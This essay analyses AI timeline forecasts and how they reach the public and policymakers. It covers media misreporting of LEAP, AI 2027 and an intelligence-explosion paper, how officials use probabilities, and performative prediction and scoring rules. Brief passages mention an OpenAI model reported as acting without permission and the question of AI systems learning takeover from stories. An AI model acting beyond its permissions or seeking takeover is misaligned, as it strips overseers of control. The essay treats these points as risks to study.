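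The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and Good Judgment disagreed again in July, when FRI announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The data could not establish a difference, though one may exist. FRI's blog post listed the main caveats under a separate heading, including that its comparison with the superforecasters' old answers becomes less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment complains that these caveats came so late in FRI's thread on X that most casual readers would miss them. FRI plans to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026. Good Judgment thinks the new comparison will also become less reliable over time unless the superforecasters can work in teams and update their forecasts, as they normally do.

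A short summary can keep most of what readers need. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of forecasters in a table that lists a definition, a survey year and weaknesses beside most of the dates. The review still contains small errors. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that does every task better *or* more cheaply than people, while AI Impacts requires both, which is harder to achieve. Its table also uses the Metaculus forecast from January 2025, a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, although the text above the table gives a newer date of 2029.

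### From LEAP to "superintelligent AI"

The first LEAP results, released in November 2025, reached many readers through Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The article's 23% figure came from a question about a "rapid" scenario for the end of 2030, not about superintelligence. Gizmodo treated superintelligence and AGI as the same thing and said the scenario largely matched Silicon Valley's description of it. It also reported the 23% as a probability, a mistake FRI had made too.

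Gizmodo also left out the other two scenarios. The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario, which leaves about 49% for the middle one. The experts thus expected rapid progress to be only slightly less popular than slow progress, but a reader who sees only the 23% may think they dismissed it. The article also counted superforecasters as experts, although FRI reports the two groups separately.

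Part of the framing came from FRI's post *Introducing LEAP*, where FRI wrote that the panel's forecasts and predictions by the heads of AI companies "diverge sharply". FRI quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Gizmodo used the first three but left out Hassabis, whose prediction was the most cautious of the four, AGI in perhaps five to ten years.

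The body of Gizmodo's article was better than its headline. It quoted two experts' reasons for doubting rapid change and reported that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI in an earlier FRI study. FRI later corrected the 23% in its own post, but an automatically generated summary in the comments below the post still describes it as a chance.

### A later date for *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, met similar problems when it released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists errors in articles by the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*. Some implied that the team had been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. Several compared the team's old most likely year with a new median, or presented results based on Eli Lifland's settings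 as Daniel Kokotajlo's view.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years counting from the middle of 2028. Comparing the new median with the middle of 2027, the earlier most likely year, makes the change look like three and a half years.

The project accepts some of the blame. It had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and its website showed Lifland's settings by default until after the articles appeared. Some articles were also more careful than their headlines. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* has almost the same headline as the *Guardian* article, but its text explains that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected a later date.

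### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

Twenty-two researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* on 28 September 2026. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that if AI systems come to do the research that improves AI, years of progress could take months or less. In their summary, they call the evidence preliminary and say "some experts" think AI research could be fully automated within the next few years.

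The two English-language technology outlets that covered the paper that day led with the warning and the appeal to governments. Olson (2026) wrote in Axios that some of AI's top minds think we are not ready (*"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). Stan (2026) wrote in The Next Web that automating AI research "could trigger" an intelligence explosion (*The window for action may close*). Neither headline gave a date or a probability, which suits a paper that makes conditional claims.

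*AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), on the South Korean site iNews24, mentions human extinction as the worst case in its opening paragraph. It also reports the researchers' view that most AI research projects that now take months could be automated within two years. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, the paper attributes this forecast to "some tentative extrapolations", which point to mid-2028. The dates are almost the same, but the Korean article presents a tentative calculation as the opinion of 22 famous scientists. *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'* (סרוגים), on the Israeli site Srugim, also attributes the claim to the researchers but dates it only to "the coming years".

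Headlines went further, such as that of 최 (2026) in the daily *Seoul Shinmun*, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”*, which means roughly "In an intelligence explosion, humanity perishes". The article's first sentence adds that this could happen in an extreme case. The article later describes the concern as already becoming reality, citing an OpenAI model that acted without permission. The incident is a reason to worry about control of AI, but it does not show that AI progress is about to become explosive.

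According to the headline of 董's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a year of today's AI progress may in future take only five weeks. The article explains that the researchers base this figure on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research capacity to make the next one come faster. Estimates from three areas of AI research put *r* at about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI research becomes fully automated and returns stay that high, progress could be ten times faster after about 18 months, and a year's progress would then take about five weeks (52/10). The headline includes the word "may" but omits the assumptions that research is fully automated and that returns stay high.

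An account does not always get worse as more outlets retell it. The Greek site InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) relies on Axios for the paper's caveats, yet still reports that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion, and that the company researchers signed in a personal capacity. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, which retells the *Guardian*'s account in Romanian, keeps "could" and "preliminary evidence". These few articles are not a representative sample, but in each the text was more qualified than the shortest version of the claim.

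### Official reports, hearings and briefings

Officials also find forecasts in documents that experts write for them. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support. Its second edition, published in February 2026, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible in its summary: progress could slow or level off, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically, for example because AI speeds up AI research. It does not give a probability for each.

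Describing three paths without giving their probabilities preserves the disagreement among experts, which most headlines leave out, and is probably the most that a large group of writers with different views can agree on. But an official who reads the description cannot tell whether dramatic acceleration has a 5% or a 40% chance, and may assume that the three paths are equally likely. Surveys such as LEAP offer numbers, but an official would have to look for them and understand what question the respondents answered.

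Stanford University's annual AI Index is a common source of figures for policymakers. It mainly collects measurements, such as benchmark scores, investment and new laws, so officials have to do most of the forecasting themselves. Government foresight units do more of the forecasting for them, although the British scenarios for 2030 don't include probabilities.

Legislative hearings let forecasters speak to politicians directly. In July 2023, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks if nobody put safeguards in place. A hearing leaves a public record of the forecaster's own words, including any conditions on the forecast, and politicians can ask what a term means. But the committee chooses the witnesses, and a few minutes of questions are rarely enough to examine how someone arrived at a date.

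Private briefings allow longer discussion, and officials can admit without embarrassment that they don't understand something. They are also the hardest route to study, because unless a participant publishes notes, outsiders can't check whether the forecaster mentioned the definition behind a forecast or the spread of estimates.

Forecasts can lose their definitions and probabilities by the time politicians cite them. In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that AI had once been expected to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that the Commission now expected this in 2026. She did not define the milestone or say how likely it was. When critics asked for the evidence, the Commission pointed to public statements by the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and Altman. The 2050 date resembles the results of older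 surveys of researchers. If it came from those surveys, much of the 24-year change reflects a switch from citing researchers to citing chief executives, rather than anyone revising their forecast.

### Vance and Krishnan

The forecast best known for reaching the White House is *AI 2027*. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast. On 15 May 2025, the *New York Times* published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). The interview also carried the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", although Kokotajlo's own forecast was by then 2028.

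Six days later, Ross Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance on his podcast (RealClearReligion, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Vance told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He did not name the paper, which is probably why the Irish Examiner writes only that he "appeared to reference" *AI 2027*.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He worried that China might continue while the US paused, and that Americans could end up enslaved to AI controlled by China.

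It is hard to tell whether *AI 2027* changed Vance's views without knowing what he thought before he read it. He mentioned the race with China but not the ending in which it leads to disaster for both countries. He had also argued against excessive caution in a speech in Paris in February 2025, before the scenario was published. But he treated a pause as an open question rather than rejecting it outright, and the scenario may have led him to take the danger more seriously.

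In November 2025, Kokotajlo acknowledged that progress was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Gary Marcus, who had criticised the scenario from the start, describes the reaction of Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, as anger that someone had sold him what Marcus calls "a bill of goods" (Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*).

If the description is right, Krishnan either had not heard of the distinction between the most likely year and the median or was not persuaded by it. People remembered the one year in the title. An official who lost trust in the scenario because its date moved later would also have had a reason to reconsider it in April 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding earlier. Krishnan left the White House at the end of June 2026 without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser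 Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

Marcus goes much further, claiming that the United States has built its entire national AI policy around the idea that AGI was imminent. He notes that many of the scenario's talking points turned up in Washington. But similar talking points are weak evidence of influence, since officials had been worried about competition with China for years. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, two and a half years before *AI 2027* came out.

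It therefore takes different evidence to show that a policymaker read a forecast, cited it or acted on it. Vance's statement is good evidence that he read *AI 2027*, and his answer to Douthat shows that he was willing to refer to it in public. Neither shows that the forecast changed any of his decisions. Showing that would take something like a memo in which officials changed their recommendation and gave the forecast as the reason.

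### Why officials ignore probabilities

In June 2026, Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger of FRI and Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, discussed how policymakers use forecasts. In Harvard Kennedy School's account of the event (2026), Tetlock criticises experts for favouring vague phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He also thinks prominent forecasters have little reason to give numbers, because they can lose status if they are wrong and at best keep it if they are right.

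People can agree on the wording of a forecast but have different probabilities in mind. In 1951, US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which "very likely" means a chance above 90%. Many readers took the phrase to mean a much lower chance, even when they had a table of definitions. Printing the number beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning. Writers of reports on AI could do the same with almost no effort.

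Some officials fear that a precise number will make decision-makers overconfident. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in 2017 with national security professionals, who read about hypothetical decisions with the chances given either in words or in numbers. Those given numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information. However, when participants estimated the chances themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate. These results favour giving officials numbers from skilled forecasters over asking officials to produce their own.

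Readers may take less notice of a forecast's range than of its central estimate. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers who read the results of development programmes paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Their experiments did not use forecasts of AGI, whose ranges cover decades, so we don't know whether officials shown a central estimate of 2050 and a range of 2039 to 2065 would plan for the range or remember only 2050.

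A well-presented forecast is of little use if it answers the wrong question. Harvard Kennedy School reports Karger's view that researchers often start with the academic literature, when they should ask what policymakers care about and how forecasting could help. Good Judgment, despite its quarrel with FRI, agrees, and warns that forecasting otherwise risks becoming "a parlor game". An employment ministry could use the probability that graduate unemployment will pass a certain level before its next budget, but it can do little with a predicted date for AGI.

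Kayyem described a different view of the work from inside government. She expects disasters to happen and measures success by the harm that officials avoid, such as 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000. An official with that aim needs to know what to prepare while there is still time to do it. Kayyem also wants predictions to take her "up to the point of decision" and a person to be responsible for what follows. That makes a forecast with no explanation hard to use, because the official has to defend the decision and cannot defend a number she does not understand.

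Officials sometimes act on research when it comes with an obvious next step. In an experiment covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became about ten percentage points more likely to send such letters. The mayors could introduce this cheap measure at once, but an official who hears that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 still has to work out how to respond.

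## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the probability of what it forecasts. For example, if a ministry reads that AI-assisted cyberattacks will probably shut down hospitals and pays for better defences, the attacks may fail, and the forecaster will look like an alarmist. Forecasts about AI can be self-affecting because the people who build, fund and regulate AI read them.

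The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of the problem in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw, and the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. A self-defeating forecast, which he called a suicidal prophecy, leads people to act in a way that stops it coming true. For example, if a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

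Twenty years before Merton, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued that any economic forecast published with authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. This goes too far, as an invented example shows. A forecaster publishes a probability *q* that AI will cause a certain disaster within ten years. The higher the published figure, the more precautions people take, and the true risk that remains is

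*t* = 0.5 − 0.4*q*.

If the forecaster publishes 0%, nobody takes precautions and the risk is 50%. If the forecaster publishes 100%, people do everything they can and the risk falls to 10%.

### Forecasts that come true despite the response

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can come true even when people respond to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023) that this requires the outcome to lie within fixed limits, as a probability does, and the response to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

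When the forecast *q* is 0, the true risk *t* cannot be below it, because no risk is below 0%. When *q* is 1, *t* cannot be above it. If *t* changes continuously as *q* rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal for at least one value of *q*. In the example, they are equal when *q* = 0.5 − 0.4*q*, so *q* = 0.5/1.4, or about 36%. Publishing a forecast of 36% prompts enough precautions to reduce the risk to 36%, so the forecast is accurate even though it changed the risk.

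The theorem shows only that such a forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will respond. A forecaster who thought the response was half as strong as it really is, 0.2 instead of 0.4, would publish 42%, and the true risk would then be 33%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how strongly people respond to forecasts of AI.

There may be no accurate forecast if the response is not continuous. Suppose the risk is 50% without precautions and 10% with them, and a government takes every precaution if the forecast is above 30% and none otherwise. Any forecast of 30% or less is then too low, and any higher forecast is too high. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example about Covid-19, in which a forecast of many infections leads to social distancing,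 which prevents them.

A forecaster in this position could still be right on average by choosing at random between 30% and a figure slightly above it. The disaster would happen half the time after the first forecast and a tenth of the time after the second, or 30% overall. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can efficiently find calibrated forecasts of this kind however people respond, but also shows that such forecasts can be very poor. In his example, a calibrated forecaster who always says about 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, while one who says 0% or 100% has an error of 0.01, because people's response makes either forecast almost true. Choosing at random also helps little with an event that can happen only once.

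In other cases, several forecasts would be accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that uses an AI to predict whether a bank will suffer a run. Because of how readers respond in the example, a published probability of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct. Depositors would much prefer 10%, but a newspaper that aims only for accuracy has no reason to choose it. Similarly, a forecast of early AGI could be accurate if publishing it attracted enough investment, and a forecast of later AGI could be accurate if publishing it did not.

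### Why the best score no longer goes to the honest forecast

Strictly proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if the forecast cannot affect the event. In the example, the expected Brier score is

*t*(1 − *t*) + (*q* − *t*)² = 0.5 − 1.4*q* + 1.8*q*².

Here the published figure also changes the first term, the uncertainty of the event itself. The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at *q* = 1.4/3.6, or about 39%.

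| Published risk | True risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.500 |
| 35.7% (self-consistent) | 35.7% | 0.230 |
| **38.9% (best score)** | 34.4% | **0.228** |
| 50% | 30% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.900 |

A forecaster who publishes a slightly too high figure moves the true risk further from 50%, which makes the event easier to predict. This improves the score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it. The logarithmic score has almost the same effect, and its best value is also about 39%.

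The incentive to exaggerate is tiny in this case, but it grows with the forecaster's influence. For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' results imply that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most the strength of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. Here the limit is 0.4 × 11.1, or 4.4 percentage points, which equals the gap in the table. In their simulations of self-fulfilling forecasts, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

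A forecaster who cares more about preventing the disaster than about their score has a much stronger reason to exaggerate. Publishing a forecast of 100% cuts the risk to 10%, the lowest level possible in the example. But that forecast falsely presents a one-in-ten chance as a certainty, and it may also damage the forecaster's credibility.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such cases for machine learning. They distinguish two properties:

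- A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have a lower expected error on the outcomes that follow from publishing it. In the example, this is 36%.
- A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected error when each possible forecast is judged on the outcomes that would follow from publishing that one. With squared error, this is 39%.

Engineers often reach a stable forecast by retraining a model whenever its predictions have changed people's behaviour. If the forecaster in the example first publishes 50%, the true risk is 30%. Publishing 30% next raises it to 38%, and the following figures are 35% and 36%. The figures settle because each correction is 0.4 times the size of the last. If people responded strongly enough to each forecast, the corrections would grow instead. Nobody can watch AGI arrive repeatedly, so forecasters would have to watch how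 people respond and adjust their estimates before the event.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to get a low error: learning, which means predicting the existing world better, and steering, which means moving the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. If the head of an AI company predicts AGI by a certain year and then spends billions of dollars trying to build it by then, they are partly steering. A correct prediction from them is therefore weaker evidence of forecasting skill than the same prediction from an outsider.

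Oesterheld and colleagues later showed how to design scoring rules for events with two outcomes so that the best-scoring forecast is as close as desired to the truth, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. No rule can guarantee this for events with three or more outcomes. Even with two, the rules are impractical, because the reward for accuracy might have to be millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another. Prediction markets do better in theory. If each trader has little weight, nobody gains much by steering the outcome, and the market's forecast ends up close to a self-consistent one. For the same reason, a large crowd of forecasters should have less incentive to steer than one famous author.

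### Short timelines and the race to build AI

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could bring it closer. People often cite Moore's law as a precedent. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chip makers later used the trend in shared industry roadmaps, so each company aimed to keep up partly because it expected the others to. It is hard to tell how much this sped up progress, since better chips would have sold well anyway.

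Forecasts could affect AI development by changing how investors and companies behave. Investors may pay for more computing power if they expect AGI within a few years. A company that thinks the race is nearly over has less reason to delay a product for safety testing, because a few months might decide who wins. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, attributed some severe harms to competition that leads developers to neglect safety. The expert's comment is a reason to worry about races, but it does not show that forecasts cause them.

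The argument about states is close to Merton's story of the bank, in that a false belief about a rival could become true because people act on it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the claim that the US–China race for dominance in AI began as a fiction, promoted mostly in the West and often by people who benefit from it. On this view, the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race takes hold.

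The opposite argument is that short timelines prompt precautions. A government that expects dangerous AI in three years cannot leave the problem to its successors, as it could if it expected the danger in 2050. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to support a moratorium on superintelligence.

A government chooses its response based on what it expects the winner to get. Suppose it values losing the race to a rival at −10 and an even chance of winning at 0, so that joining the race gains it 10 points. If joining also raises the probability of a catastrophe valued at −100, joining is the better choice only if it raises that probability by less than about 10 percentage points. A forecast of powerful AI that its owner can control therefore encourages a race, while a forecast of AI that nobody can control discourages one. If a forecast gives only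 a date, readers have to decide for themselves which kind of AI to expect.

### Kokotajlo's reply to the critics of *AI 2027*

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks that detailed predictions can also make a future seem inevitable. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation with Jessica of the magazine Reboot, she objects that *AI 2027* made its story seem settled and didn't show readers where they could change it. A friend who works on AI safety told her it was depressing. If people who might have prevented a bad outcome give up, the forecast becomes more likely to come true even if it doesn't speed up AI.

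Jessica mentions that some of Hillary Clinton's supporters may not have bothered to vote in 2016 because forecasts gave her such a high chance of winning. Few people would admit to this, but Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested the effect in a game that simulated elections. They found that people voted less when forecasts gave one side a high probability of winning. The cases differ because these voters thought the result was safe, whereas discouraged readers of *AI 2027* would think disaster was certain.

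Huang reports that Kokotajlo said his team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to influence events that much. He also said people would understand the team's policy recommendations better if they first saw where the world was heading. Huang thinks he underestimates his influence, and asked why the team had not published the forecast and the recommendations together. The team published the recommendations in a later scenario, *AI 2040*, 15 months after *AI 2027*.

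Kokotajlo gave a fuller answer in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun. He worries that AI companies will use *AI 2027* to raise money and go faster, and that they will cite it, along with the threat from China, as a reason to cut corners on safety. But he thinks it makes little difference to what they do, because they would find other excuses without it, and that the benefits of public awareness are worth the risk. He compares silence to telling the passengers on a bus not to mention the cliff ahead in case the driver accelerates. He still says the concern is serious and sometimes keeps him awake.

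Kokotajlo's first argument depends on *AI 2027* having little influence, and his second depends on it having a lot. Both can hold if the public learned something from it that the companies already knew. Kokotajlo says that many people at these companies do expect something like his scenario. This is a reasonable defence for the companies, but it is less convincing for governments and investors, who may not have expected AGI soon until they read forecasts like his. The bus analogy also works only if the passengers want the driver to brake, and some officials may instead want their own country to reach AGI first.

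Sun also asked whether AI systems might learn to take over by reading stories such as *AI 2027* in their training data. Kokotajlo answered that nobody should trust a system whose behaviour depends on whether it has read such stories, even after a company removes them. He is right that this dependence would be a sign of poor engineering, but poorly engineered systems can still do harm, so his answer is not a reason to leave the stories in.

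Nobody appears to have measured whether short timelines cause more racing or more precaution. Researchers could randomly give officials or investors an early date, a late date or no date, with or without a warning that the AI might be uncontrollable, and then ask them to divide a budget between speed and safety. This would show whether the forecast made them favour speed or safety, though people may choose differently in an experiment than in real life. Internal documents would be stronger evidence, especially a budget or launch plan that was revised soon after a forecast appeared and cited it as the reason. Simply comparing forecasts with later spending would give much weaker evidence, because a new AI system can change both.

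### What can still be checked

A forecaster can avoid much of the problem by stating what would happen under each response. In the worked example, the risk is 50% without precautions and 10% with all of them. Both figures are accurate whatever the forecaster publishes, and an official can use them to see how much the precautions would reduce the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional questions because a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance knows little about whether a given action would change that chance.

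The 50% figure is the forecast risk if nobody responds, which differs from the risk if nobody publishes a forecast, because people might take some precautions anyway. If they took as many as a published figure of 20% would prompt, the risk without a forecast would be 42%, and publishing 36% would reduce it by only six percentage points. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) measures the effect of publication against outcomes without a forecast, a baseline that Perdomo and colleagues' theory did not include.

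Forecasts conditional on a named policy are similar in form to climate projections for different levels of emissions. Boeken and colleagues show that such forecasts work if the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy. If a warning about AI leads to a licensing law but also attracts investors, the forecast has to be conditional on both the law and the level of investment.

The question must also make clear whether it is about the effect of adopting a policy or about the worlds in which governments are likely to adopt it. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Without a law, the risk of catastrophe is 60% if AI is dangerous and 4% if it is fairly safe. A law halves the risk in both cases. Governments pass the law 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is fairly safe. Although the law halves the risk, the risk is 27% in worlds with the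 law and 14% in worlds without it, because governments are more likely to pass the law if AI is dangerous. A careless reader would conclude from these figures that the law roughly doubles the risk.

Ordinary scoring can still fail for conditional forecasts, because only one of the conditions will come about and nobody can check the forecasts for the others. A forecaster could say that the risk without precautions is 90% when she believes it is 50%. If the warning persuades the government to act, she will never lose points for this figure, and she will probably score better because the event has become easier to predict. One of Boeken and colleagues' remedies ties part of her reward to how well the decision turns out. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes making several forecasters compete, so that no one gains by making an event easier for everyone to predict.

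Another option is to score forecasts over periods too short for people to respond much to them, as some researchers did during the Covid-19 pandemic. This could work for forecasts of benchmark scores a few months ahead, but not for forecasts of the arrival of AGI.

When a predicted disaster does not happen, readers need to know what precautions people took. The best-known example is the year-2000 computer problem. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power stations and government offices, and organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the warnings had been exaggerated.

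The quiet New Year was weak evidence that the warnings had been wrong. Suppose a reader initially gave them a 50% chance of being right. If they were right, the chance of serious disruption was 80% without repairs and 5% with them. If they were wrong, it was 2% either way. After repairs, a quiet New Year was almost as likely if the warnings were right (95%) as if they were wrong (98%), so it should lower the reader's estimate only to 49%. Without repairs, a quiet New Year would have lowered it to 17%. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) makes a similar point about epidemics, where a forecast can look wrong largely because people acted on it.

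Sceptics argue more convincingly that countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and still had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that countries that started late could use fixes developed elsewhere, and that some of them depended less on old computer systems. To judge between these arguments, investigators would need to know which systems each country had repaired and how well similar systems had worked without repairs.

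Engineers could also test the warnings directly by copying an unrepaired system, setting its clock forward to 2000 and seeing whether it failed. If it did, the warning about that system was right, even if the repaired version ran perfectly in January. AI companies can similarly test a model without its safeguards in a closed environment. Such a test can show what the safeguards prevent in that model, but not what would have happened if governments and rival companies had ignored the warning.

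## What a forecast is worth to a decision

Organisations that repaired their computers before 2000 had to decide whether the danger justified the expense. Meteorologists use a simple model for such choices, the cost–loss rule. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. Taking the precaution costs *C* whatever happens, and going without it costs *pL* on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

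*p* > *C*/*L*.

If *C* is 10 and *L* is 100, the threshold is 10%, so an official deciding whether to pay for better defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks should buy them if she puts the chance of a serious attack above 10%. A new forecast that raises her estimate from 12% to 40% doesn't change what she should do, because she should already buy the defences at 12%. A much smaller rise, from 8% to 12%, does change it because her estimate crosses the threshold.

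The threshold depends on how well the precaution works. Defences that prevent only half of the loss are worth buying when *p* exceeds 10/50, or 20%. The move from 12% to 40% then changes the choice, but the move from 8% to 12% does not. Someone who could not survive the loss should act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with it rather than without it. To calculate it, the official has to start before she sees the forecast and consider every forecast she might receive.

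Suppose she gives an attack an 8% chance. Without a forecast, she would not buy the defences, and her expected cost would be 8. She can commission a forecast that she trusts, and she thinks it has an 80% chance of being 4% and a 20% chance of being 24%. If the forecast is 4%, she would still not buy the defences, and her expected cost would be 4. If it is 24%, she would buy them for 10. Her expected cost with the forecast is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, so the forecast is worth 8 − 5.2 = 2.8 to her, and she should not pay more than that for it.

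| Estimate before the forecast | What the forecast may say | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% (four times in five) or 24% | 8 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 8% or 12%, equally likely | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 26% | 12% or 40%, equally likely | 10 | 10 | **0** |
| 8% | 0% or 100% (perfect foresight) | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

The forecast in the third row moves her estimate by 14 percentage points but is worth nothing, because she would buy the defences either way. The one in the second row moves it by only two points but has some value.

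### Medians, early tails and choices that suit any date

By the same reasoning, different decisions depend on different parts of an AI timeline. The LEAP experts' answers from spring 2026 imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

A foundation that funds AI safety research may want to spend all its money by the time AGI arrives. If finishing a year early is as bad as finishing a year late, it should aim for the median, about 2057. But it may think finishing a year late is three times as bad, because money left over after AGI arrives can no longer influence how companies build it. Planning to finish one year later then adds three units of harm if AGI has already arrived and avoids one if it hasn't. The expected harms added and avoided are equal when the chance that AGI has arrived is 25%, which on the experts' figures is around 2042. The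 foundation can also revise its plan every year, so an error in today's median matters less than it would if the foundation could choose only once.

A government deciding whether to prepare an emergency plan for AGI in the 2030s needs the forecast's probability of AGI by 2039. If the plan costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth preparing when that probability exceeds 10%, as the experts' 20% does. A new survey that moved the median from 2057 to 2070 but left the 20% unchanged should not affect the decision. Conversely, two advisers who agree on the median but give 20% and 5% for 2039 should disagree about whether to prepare the plan.

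Some choices make sense for any plausible AGI arrival date. A computer science graduate who wants to protect hospitals from cyberattacks can do useful work whether AGI arrives in 2032 or 2070, since criminals attack hospitals already. A more accurate forecast wouldn't help her choose a field, but it may still help her choose her training, because a six-year doctorate would be a poor choice if AGI arrived in the fifth year. An option that does some good whenever AGI arrives can still be worse than its alternatives for the most likely date.

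### Questions chosen to change minds

A question about 2100 will not resolve in time to help anyone decide what to do now. Forecasters can instead look for cruxes, the nearer events that participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration used to explore their disagreement. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests a more systematic way to find cruxes.

The FRI team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would greatly change their estimate. A conditional tree branches on whether each of these events happens, and each path ends with the chance of extinction given the outcomes along it. FRI staff turned the events into 75 questions with exact resolution rules.

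Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute forecasting each of the 75 questions. FRI used these forecasts and other ratings to draw up a shortlist, and the same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question.

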